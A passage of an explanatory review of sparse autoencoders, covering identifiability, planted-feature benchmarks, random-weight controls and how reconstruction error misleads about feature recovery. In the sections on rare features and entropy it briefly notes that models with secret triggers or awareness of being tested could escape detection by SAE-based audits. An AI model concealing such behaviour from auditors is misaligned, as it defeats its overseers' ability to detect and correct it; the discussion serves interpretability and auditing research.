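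The full rotated code keeps all the information in the original. For example, 0.71z′₁ − 0.71z′₂ recovers the strength of "French". Gupte and colleagues point out that for every linear probe on the original code, there is one on the rotated code with identical predictions, so a probe on the full code can't be used to choose between the two codes either.

More data may not help recover the original features. If the feature strengths are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the activations in the example form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation, so even an infinite sample could not reveal the original axes. The model is then not identifiable, meaning that different parameters can produce the same distribution of data. Statisticians have long known this problem as factor rotation, and *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem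 and Monti, 2023) reviews it.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Independent component analysis (ICA) resolves the linear case by assuming that the sources are independent and not Gaussian. For example, if two independent sources are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, their mixture (s₁ + s₂)/√2 equals −1.41, 0 or 1.41, and 0 is twice as likely as either extreme. The mixture's distribution is therefore closer to a bell curve than either source's. Because mixing generally brings independent variables closer to Gaussian, ICA can recover the sources, up to order and scale, by searching for the least Gaussian directions.

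This fails if the sources can mix in nonlinear ways. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any two or more independent sources with a density, infinitely many invertible functions mix every source into every output but leave the joint distribution unchanged. One can build such a function by converting each source to a Gaussian, rotating the results and converting back. The mixed sources then fit the data exactly as well as the true ones, so no method can tell from the data which are right without assumptions about both the model and the data.

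Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 autoencoders with six methods on seven image datasets whose true factors were known. Random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick good models without using the true factors as labels.

Extra information can make even the nonlinear problem solvable. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, add an observed variable u, such as the time of each measurement x, that changes how the sources are distributed. They train a network to tell true pairs of x and u from pairs in which u is random, and prove that this recovers the sources under their assumptions. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) notes that this approach needs many distinct values of u, which can be hard to obtain.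 Its alternative needs no u but restricts which sources affect which measurements.

Sparse autoencoders use neither kind of help. They usually treat each activation as a separate example and ignore its position in the text. They instead assume that activations are linear sums of features and that only a few features are active at once.

### What sparsity requires

In the table above, the original code has one active entry for each single-feature text and two for the mixed text. The rotated code has the reverse. If a share p of the texts have only one feature and the rest have both, the original code averages 2 − p active entries and the rotated code 1 + p. Choosing the sparser code therefore recovers the true features only if p is above one half. In a collection where French texts are mostly legal ones, it would select the rotated dictionary.

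Most SAEs don't allow negative entries, but they can represent one with a latent that points the opposite way. An SAE with four latents, one for each of the two rotated directions and their opposites, can rebuild every vector in the plane exactly. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that trained SAEs often contain such opposing pairs.

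Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give conditions under which sparsity does settle the features. Suppose there are n features. The conditions are:

1. Each input has only a small, bounded number of active features.
2. A feature is reasonably strong on average when it is active.
3. No feature shares more than a small fraction of its appearances with any other single feature. This fraction must be well below 1/√n.
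4. The feature directions are nearly at right angles to one another.

Any other decomposition of the same data that meets these conditions must then have nearly the same directions, though their order and scale may differ and a feature may be split into several parts. In simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as the overlap approached 1/√n, or about 0.06.

The third condition is very hard to meet for language. With a million features, the limit would be one appearance in a thousand. A feature for "contract" would break it, since contracts are almost always legal texts and "law" would be active nearly every time "contract" was.

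Dorrell shows that an SAE can lower its training loss by misrepresenting such hierarchies. The loss in that analysis is the squared error plus a penalty on the total strength of the code, with every direction fixed at length one. Suppose "law" and "contract" are at right angles, and a contract activates both with strength 1, for a total of 2. If the second latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can represent the contract alone with strength 1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is lower, so training favors this solution. The "law" latent now activates on statutes and court rulings but not on contracts, a fault called feature absorption. An auditor who used that latent to search for legal texts would miss every contract, although the model itself may represent them as legal.

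### Rebuilding activations without recovering features

An SAE is scored on how well it reconstructs the activation x, which is a mixture of features, and never on how well it recovers their true strengths z. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare the errors in x and z in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume superposition, meaning that a model stores more features than its activation has entries, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. In their example, three features share two entries and have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

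Suppose the true strengths are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). The second and third features largely cancel, which leaves the activation (0.5, 0.2). An SAE that has learned the three correct directions computes the code (0.5, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs the activation with zero error. Yet the squared error in the feature strengths is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, because the code gives the second feature, which is actually the strongest, a strength of only 0.2, below the first feature's 0.5, and omits the third.

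Cui and colleagues derive a general formula for an SAE with the correct directions. With e for the difference between the true strengths and the SAE's code, it is

reconstruction error − feature error = eᵀ(WᵀW − I)e

In the example, the right-hand side is −1.28. The matrix WᵀW − I measures how much the directions overlap, and it can't be zero under superposition. The SAE can't change this matrix, because W is part of the model. The gap is guaranteed to close only if e is zero, meaning the SAE recovers the features exactly.

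They prove that this happens when features are extremely sparse and no two directions form an angle of less than 90 degrees. In the limit of extreme sparsity, almost every input with any active features has only one, so nothing can cancel. Ordinary practice is far from this limit. If features occur independently, an active feature is alone 95 percent of the time only when the average input has about 0.05 active features. Nelson and colleagues set their SAEs to use 40 latents per input.

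Even with extreme sparsity, some kinds of SAE can fail to recover the true features. Cui and colleagues prove that the solution is unique when there are as many latents as features and the encoder is the transpose of the decoder. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) drop both restrictions, as real SAEs often do, and find solutions with essentially zero reconstruction loss in which no learned direction matches a true one. Their remedy, feature anchoring, ties some of the learned directions to known ones, so it needs some features that are already known from another source.

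### When two runs agree

Nobody can check whether an SAE has found the true features of a real model, so Nelson and colleagues ask only whether two SAEs trained separately on the same data find the same features, up to order and sign. If the features differ, at least one SAE must be wrong.

Agreement on the dictionary is not enough. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder has a rival with the same reconstruction accuracy that activates different latents on some inputs. The remedy is a dictionary D that roughly preserves the length of sparse codes:

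(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

If two codes z and z′ both rebuild x from the same dictionary with squared error at most ε, their reconstructions are at most 2√ε apart. If the inequality also holds for the difference between the codes, then ‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2√ε/√(1 − δ). Nelson and colleagues extend the argument to two separately trained dictionaries, provided the data contain varied enough combinations of latents.

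Low reconstruction error helps to guarantee that separate runs agree, but current errors are too high for the guarantee to be very useful. The best SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, had an average squared error of 0.148 on activations of length one. Under the simple bound, the codes could still differ by 0.77 at that level of error, even if δ is zero. The codes have a length of about one.

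The measurements on Pythia-160M show that, in practice, reconstruction error is a poor indicator of agreement between runs. In the table, dictionary similarity is the average cosine similarity between matched directions from two runs, and latent overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Sparse autoencoder | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Latent overlap |
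|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (TopK) | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Allows negative entries | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Also favours directions at right angles | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Also has a multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The SAE version with the lowest error agreed least from run to run, so someone who chose an SAE by its error would have picked the least repeatable one. The same was true on an image model. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low agreement to difficulties in training the more flexible encoder.

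Agreement between training runs doesn't establish that the features they find are the model's true features. PCA gives the same components every time if their variances differ, yet those components can be mixtures of features. Two SAEs could likewise both learn a "law" latent that doesn't activate on contracts, because the training objective rewards it in both runs.

A more radical approach is to change the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says overlapping directions are probably unavoidable in language models. It describes work that fine-tunes a model together with its SAE and forces the SAE's directions to be orthogonal, so that each activation has only one decomposition. This comes close to building known features into the model, but an auditor then learns about the altered model, which may differ from the one its developers released.

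### Substitutes for the missing teacher

For models as they are, researchers replace the missing teacher with something else that they can check:

- Planted features: they build artificial activations from known directions and count how many an autoencoder recovers.
- Random controls: they compare a trained autoencoder with one whose directions are random, to see how much of its score depends on having learned anything.
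- The model's own behaviour: they run the model on the reconstructed activations and measure how far its predictions change.
- Checkable claims about the input: if the code is a written description, they compare its statements with the text that the model received.
- An earlier version of the model: they keep an autoencoder trained on that version fixed and measure how well it rebuilds the activations of later ones.

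## Sparse autoencoders tested on planted features

Researchers who plant the features know the correct dictionary, so they can compare it with the one a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. This comparison tests whether an SAE that reconstructs well has also found the right features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The design of SAEs rests on superposition, the assumption that a model represents more features than its activation has entries. The activation is then the sum

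x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m

where f₁ to f_m are the feature directions and a₁ to a_m are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For two random directions, its typical size is about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. Features therefore interfere with one another only slightly, as long as few are active at once.

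Researchers use an SAE to undo this sum. Its encoder and decoder are

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of z are the latents, and the columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary. The code is very wide. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues use 32 latents for every entry of the activation, or 73,728 in total. To keep the code sparse, the training loss adds a penalty on the total strength of the latents:

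loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

A larger λ leaves fewer latents active. The average number of active latents per input is called L0. The penalty has the side effect of shrinking latents that ought to be strong, and several newer designs control L0 in other ways:

- TopK keeps the k strongest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the strongest b × k latents across a batch of b inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others.
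- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and sets it to zero below that threshold.
- Matryoshka requires the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on, which pushes general features to the front.

The argument for trusting an SAE's features is that it can use only a few latents for each input, so it should reconstruct badly if its dictionary directions are wrong. Good reconstruction would then imply that the directions are right.

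### Recovering 3,200 planted directions

To test this inference, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features. Each artificial activation combined about 20 of them, with strengths near 1. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true values. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. By a standard bound on random directions, the probability of even one such match arising by chance among all the pairs is below one in a million.

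In one version of the experiment, all 3,200 features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an FVE of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK matching only 3. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the features.

The other version used unequal frequencies, which are more realistic. The most common features were active in about 6 percent of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four designs had an FVE of about 0.71, so an auditor who saw only the FVE could not have told them apart. But TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the others recovered 7 to 9 percent.

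Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, partly because a feature's contribution to the total variance is roughly proportional to how often it is active. The most common 9 percent of planted features therefore supply nearly 60 percent of the variance. The rarest half supply less than 1 percent, so an SAE can miss that half with almost no effect on its score.

By the same calculation, missing features account for little of TopK's error. If the 43 percent of features it found were the most common ones, and it had found their directions and strengths exactly, its FVE would have been about 0.98 instead of 0.71. Most of that gap must come from imprecise directions or wrong strengths, so TopK's error could fall a long way without it finding any new features.

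### Whether the test is too hard

When 3,200 features share a space of 100 dimensions, their directions overlap. If an SAE has the correct directions and scores each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction, an active feature of strength 1 scores about 1. An inactive feature should score 0, but its random overlaps with the 20 active features spread its score with a standard deviation of √(20/100), or about 0.45. As a result, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will score above 1 by chance, twice the number of active features.

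Features may be less crowded in real models. If an activation in Gemma-2-2B were a sum of 160 out of 73,728 random directions, the same calculation would give about 5 false features alongside the 160 true ones. Korznikov and colleagues chose a high ratio of features to dimensions because earlier planted tests had used a ratio of about 2, which probably makes recovery easier than it is in practice.

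All four designs trained on the same kind of data, so TopK's 99.9 percent shows that the task was possible. But Korznikov and colleagues consider its success an artifact of the simplified setup, because TopK had no similar advantage on real activations.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs in 16 settings of varying difficulty. They planted between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time, and used four levels of inequality in how often different features occurred. Existing SAEs generally did well when the features were few and equally common, but recovery fell sharply as the features became more numerous and their frequencies more unequal.

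They also tested a method with no encoder. It searches for the best sparse code for each activation under the current dictionary, then uses these codes to improve the dictionary. This method recovered nearly all the features in all 16 settings, so the data contained enough information to find them.

A similar search can separate an encoder's errors from its dictionary's. Choi and colleagues kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs fixed and recomputed the codes. The table gives their results for features that occur equally often. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between planted directions and their matched latents.

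| Planted features | Design | Similarity | FVE, SAE's own codes | FVE, recomputed codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | ReLU | 0.983 | 0.659 | 0.885 |
| 3,072 | TopK | 0.982 | 0.812 | 0.920 |
| 6,144 | ReLU | 0.970 | 0.633 | 0.872 |
| 6,144 | TopK | 0.810 | 0.646 | 0.699 |
| 9,216 | ReLU | 0.777 | 0.434 | 0.585 |
| 9,216 | TopK | 0.227 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| 12,288 | ReLU | 0.367 | 0.268 | 0.249 |
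| 12,288 | TopK | 0.181 | 0.400 | 0.423 |

Within each design, FVE falls as recovery falls, so the error gives some information about the dictionary. It is less reliable for comparing designs. With 6,144 features, TopK has a slightly higher FVE than ReLU but a clearly worse dictionary. Recomputing the codes corrects the order, which suggests that the encoder's errors had hidden the difference. With 12,288 features, the order is wrong with or without recomputed codes.

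Agreement between separate training runs was more informative. Across the settings and methods, its correlation with dictionary recovery was 0.90. Measuring agreement doesn't require planted features, so an auditor could do it on a real model, although two runs can learn the same wrong features.

Another objection is that an FVE of 0.67 or 0.71 is low. The correct dictionary with the correct strengths would score 1, so perhaps only a much lower error should count as evidence. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 ReLU SAEs on 256 features planted in 64 dimensions. The planted strengths imply an FVE above 0.998 in every setting. No SAE recovered all the features, and the average share recovered was at most 3.6 percent in any setting. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained in the more usual way on small batches, also failed to recover all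 the features.

These SAEs were not sparse, however. The planted activations had 4 to 8 active features on average, while the learned codes used about 75 to 123 latents. This exceeds the activation's 64 dimensions, so the limit on active latents no longer prevented the SAEs from copying their input. A low error is evidence about features only if L0, the number of active latents, is also low, which raises the question of how low it should be.

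### A wrong dictionary with a lower error

Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice. They plot reconstruction error against L0 for several designs and prefer the design with the lowest error at each value. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that this procedure can lead them to reject a perfectly correct dictionary.

Their worked example has two features at right angles, labeled "law" and "contract" here. Only "law" is active in 40 percent of texts, both are active in another 40 percent, and neither is active in the remaining 20 percent. Every active feature has strength 1, and the SAE may use only one latent per text. The table adds a third dictionary to the two they compare.

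| Directions of the two latents | Error, "law" only | Error, both active | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| "Law" tilted towards "contract": (0.83, 0.55) and (0, 1) | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| "Contract" tilted towards "law": (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct dictionary has the highest error of the three because on a contract it must leave out one of the two active features, while a tilted latent can cover part or all of both. In the dictionary with zero error, the "law" latent does not activate on contracts, which is the same fault that Dorrell derived from the penalty on total strength.

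Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for features at right angles to each other. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE has latents to use, slightly tilting some latent in the correct dictionary lowers its reconstruction error. Training will therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

They confirmed this with five planted features, with an average of two active at a time. They initialized an SAE with the correct dictionary and set its L0 to 1.8. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four, and the latents for those four all tilted towards it. When they reversed the correlation, so that the feature tended to be absent when the others were present, the latents tilted away from it.

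A larger experiment used 50 correlated planted features, with an average of 11 active. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned them exactly. An SAE with an L0 of 5 learned mixtures of them and had a squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. At every L0 tested below 11, the trained SAE had a lower error than the correct dictionary, so choosing by error would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary.

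An L0 that was too high also produced mixtures but left many latents correct, whereas one that was too low affected every latent. Raising L0 from 2 to 11 during training did not fully repair the damage. These results show an additional way that error can be misleading, but they do not explain the failures that Korznikov and colleagues found, because those SAEs already had the correct L0.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose checking it without labels by computing the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latents. Mixing the same feature into many latents makes them more alike, and in the planted data this average was lowest at the correct L0. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, they estimate the correct L0 to be about 200 to 250, while most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The minimum is often broad, so they recommend the check mainly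 for ruling out values that are clearly wrong.

### A benchmark with correlated and nested features

Language has more structure than independent random features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real models also have more features than any SAE has latents. The benchmark scores recovery in several ways:

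- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different planted feature and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs.
- Uniqueness is the number of different planted features that are the closest match of some latent, divided by the number of latents.
- Precision is the share of a latent's activations in which its matching feature is really active, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent is active. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R).

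*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that a recovery percentage depends on how one matches learned directions to planted ones. In one of Plascencia's settings, the SAEs recovered an average of 23 of the 256 features (about 9 percent) when a match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but only about one (less than 1 percent) when it required at least 0.95.

On the benchmark, the matching pursuit SAE was the best design for reconstruction but among the poor ones for recovering the planted features. It chooses its latents one at a time, picking the latent that best fits the activation, subtracting that latent's contribution, and repeating the procedure on what remains. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores, despite poor reconstruction.

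Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions to see why. With fewer dimensions, the planted directions overlap more, and most designs reconstructed worse. The matching pursuit SAE reconstructed better, but its MCC and F1 scores fell. They conclude that its more flexible encoder exploits accidental overlaps between directions. Stronger correlations between features also raised the FVE of most designs and slightly lowered their F1 scores.

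The best SAE had an F1 score of about 0.88. Probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not isolate. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision, so an auditor would miss fewer appearances of a feature but get more false alarms.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and also found that FVE was a poor guide to how well an SAE recovers the features. A TopK SAE with an L0 of 20 and a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 100 both had an FVE of about 0.89, but the average cosine similarity between features and their closest latents was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

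The two groups disagree about Matryoshka SAEs, which had the lowest recovery when Korznikov and colleagues tested them. The groups used different recovery measures and L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified the Matryoshka training loss to keep more latents in use. The ranking of designs is therefore less certain than the finding that reconstruction error does not determine recovery.

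Even a nearly perfect match in direction may overstate what an SAE has found. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports that up to 77 percent of the features that a degraded SAE appeared to recover were causally inert, compared with 9 percent for an excellent one. Some of the inert features had a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1.

All these experiments assume that features are directions and that activations are sums of those directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a minimum test because a design that fails when these assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work on a real model. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly those features overlap, so the percentages don't carry over to real models.

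### The arithmetic of rare features

The effect of rarity does carry over, because it depends only on how the average is computed. Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in 100,000 and accounts for 5 percent of the variance on those tokens. If the tokens are otherwise typical, an SAE that loses the feature completely has its total FVE lowered by

0.05 × 0.00001 = 0.0000005

An FVE of 0.71 would become 0.7099995, a difference that no practical comparison would reveal. When Korznikov and colleagues trained the same SAE on Gemma-2-2B from three random starting points, its FVE varied by about 0.001, which is 2,000 times as much. A held-out sample of 10,000 independent tokens has a 90 percent chance of not containing the feature. The simple certificate based on Hoeffding's inequality would require about 6 trillion independent examples to shrink its margin to 0.0000005.

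During training on the 500 million tokens that Korznikov and colleagues used, the feature would be active about 5,000 times, which may be enough to learn it. But representing a feature that is 1,000 times as common, and accounts for the same share of the variance when active, lowers the error 1,000 times as much. Training will therefore favour the common feature when latents are scarce.

Auditors often look for behaviour that is rare in ordinary text. A model might respond to a secret trigger phrase, or recognise that someone is testing it, on very few of the tokens in a general sample. An SAE could therefore have an excellent FVE on that sample but no latent for either behaviour. An auditor who found nothing suspicious among its latents could not conclude that the model lacked these behaviours.

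A missing feature would be much easier to detect on the tokens where it is active, because there its absence lowers FVE by 0.05, compared with 0.0000005 across all tokens. But to measure the error on those tokens, the auditor must first collect examples of the behaviour, and so must already know what to look for. Reconstruction error would then lose the advantage of needing no labels. Even a low error on those examples would not prove that the SAE has a latent for the feature, since the planted-feature experiments show that other latents can reconstruct an activation in its place.

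## Sparse autoencoders tested against random controls

Researchers didn't plant the features in a real language model, so they can't count how many an SAE has recovered. They can still use a null test to check whether a score depends on recovering any. They build a control in which there is little or nothing to find, or in which the SAE can't learn what is there, and compare its score with the original.

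Suppose 90 percent of the SAEs that have found real features reach a certain score, but so do 80 percent of those that haven't. If an auditor is 50 percent confident that an SAE has found real features, seeing it reach that score should raise their confidence to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53 percent. If just 5 percent of those that haven't found real features reached the score, the auditor's confidence should rise to 95 percent. When an SAE and its control tie, the score is therefore very weak evidence either way about whether the SAE has found real features.

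### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and on Meta's Llama-3-8B. They also trained three controls on the same data:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
- Near-random decoder: the directions start out random and can move, but training pushes back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting point falls below 0.8.
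- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights are random and never change, which largely fixes in advance what each latent responds to. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The comparison covered FVE and three other measures. For interpretability, a language model describes a latent based on the texts that activate it most strongly. A second model uses the description to guess which of 100 texts activate the latent, and the score is the share of correct guesses. Sparse probing trains a classifier on the single latent that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment. Random guessing gives 0.5 on both measures. Causal editing changes the latents for a word such as "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan, and tests whether other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. The score averages the success of the change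 and the preservation of the other facts.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active latents, the controls reached an FVE of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for full training. The corresponding scores were 0.87 and 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. Each control score is the best from any control on that measure, and no single control achieved all four. The table gives the separate results for BatchTopK.

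| Version | FVE | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Near-random decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Reconstruction separated trained SAEs from controls more reliably than the other measures did. Across both models, fully trained SAEs had a significantly higher FVE than the controls in all 30 comparisons, but scored significantly higher in only 21 for one-latent probing and 20 for causal editing. The gap between 0.852 and 0.785 means that the near-random decoder leaves 45 percent more error. If random directions can reach an FVE of 0.57, an auditor should judge 0.85 against that figure rather than zero.

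Some of the ties between trained SAEs and controls are uninformative because both did badly. On Llama-3-8B and on a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing, and the controls scored 0.48 to 0.52. An edit that does nothing would score 0.5, because it never changes the target fact and always preserves the others.

### Whether a direction that can turn 37 degrees is random

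Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, in 2,304 dimensions, a given feature has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within about 37 degrees (a cosine of 0.8) of any of the near-random decoder's 73,728 starting directions. No latent can therefore turn far enough to match an arbitrary feature at the 0.8 level they used for planted features. This is their reply to the objection that 37 degrees gives the decoder plenty of room to learn.

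A latent can still turn a long way towards a feature. Any direction at the limit has the form

w = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is a direction at right angles to it that training is free to choose. Since r is almost perpendicular to any given feature, w can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. Without training, even the closest of the 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09.

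Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the limit. The table adds their frozen and fully trained SAEs, which all started from directions spread evenly over the space. The frozen decoder has a lower FVE here than in the previous table, where they drew its directions to match the covariance of real activations.

| Smallest cosine allowed | Largest turn | FVE | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
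|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

A turn of 18 degrees closes 62 percent of the gap in FVE between frozen and free directions, and a turn of 37 degrees closes 84 percent. The objection is therefore right about reconstruction and causal editing, where a small amount of learning produces most of the improvement. It doesn't explain the probing scores, which are no better with limited movement than with none. The near-random control supports the narrower conclusion that an SAE can reconstruct and edit well even when none of its latents closely matches a feature.

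Ordinary training follows a similar pattern. Korznikov and colleagues found that a JumpReLU SAE reached an FVE of 0.80 after 5 percent of its training, when most of its directions had barely changed. Its final FVE was 0.86.

Both decoder controls also leave the encoder free to learn, so a latent with a random direction can still come to activate on a coherent set of texts. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent activates. Freezing the encoder removes most of this freedom. The latents in that control were much less interpretable, though about 30 percent still scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a broad concept by chance.

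### Transformers with random weights

One can also leave the SAE alone and remove the learning from the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens, using five versions of each model:

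- the trained model
- the same model before any training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the input
- a noise control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token occurs

Heap and colleagues scored interpretability by having a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and then judge whether marked tokens in new examples fitted the descriptions. On the largest model, the AUROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The random versions' FVE was also generally much closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's. The result held for SAEs of different widths and, in a subset of models, for ten times as much training data.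 In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower on interpretability than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues note that earlier studies of a one-layer language model and of chess-playing transformers also found clear differences between trained and random versions.

A random transformer preserves some of the structure in its input. If the input is a sparse sum x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same strengths z along new directions. Each word therefore keeps a consistent trace through the layers, which an SAE can find. The noise control destroys this consistency. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. They also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were. Under either explanation, the SAE finds real structure that the model did not learn.

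To look for a difference that the usual scores miss, they measured how many different tokens a latent responds to. If p_t is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples, its entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A latent that activates only on the word "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that splits its activation evenly among eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. One latent from a random model activated only on "tasks", although its automatic description referred to responsibilities and jobs in an organisational context.

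The noise control had the highest entropy of all, so high entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract. The trained model differed in having a group of latents with both high entropy and accurate descriptions. An auditor who finds a latent labelled "testing" needs to know whether it tracks the concept or just the word. If it activates only on the word "test", it will activate on mentions of a blood test and may not activate when a model recognizes that someone is evaluating it.

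### One direction that hides the rest

Random controls give FVE a better baseline, but FVE can also be high because a few entries of an activation can be enormous at certain tokens, often the first in a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that these entries caused the first principal component to carry 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. SAEs reconstruct this component almost perfectly, which raises their FVE.

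Let w be the dominant direction's share of the variance. Errors along it and errors in the remaining directions are at right angles, so their squares add up:

total FVU = w × (FVU along the direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU on everything else)

Suppose a single direction carries 90 percent of the variance (w = 0.9) and the SAE reconstructs it with negligible error. A total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.03 then means that the FVU across all the other directions is 0.03/0.1 = 0.30. The auditor sees a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.97, but the SAE explains only 70 percent of the variance in those other directions.

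| Model | Dominant direction's share | Total FVU | FVU on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |

Of the nine models for which Delisle and Tan report this breakdown, Qwen-2.5-7B has the lowest total error and the highest error outside the dominant direction. SAEs for the same model can also rank differently on the two errors. Whitening rescales the activations before training so that the principal directions have similar variances. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39 percent but multiplied the total error by 2.4, so someone who compared total errors would have rejected it.

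The dominant direction also distorts the search for important latents. An SAE can reconstruct it with one latent or with several that point partly along it and cancel one another in other directions, and the combination varies between training runs. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In five models, 44 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. An auditor who started with the top-ranked latents would therefore have spent most of the time on latents specific to one training run.

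The remedy is to subtract the dominant component, train the SAE on what remains and then add the component back. In the affected models, between 73 and 99.5 percent of the top 50 then had a counterpart. The error on everything else fell from 0.330 to 0.218 on Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5 percent on the other models.

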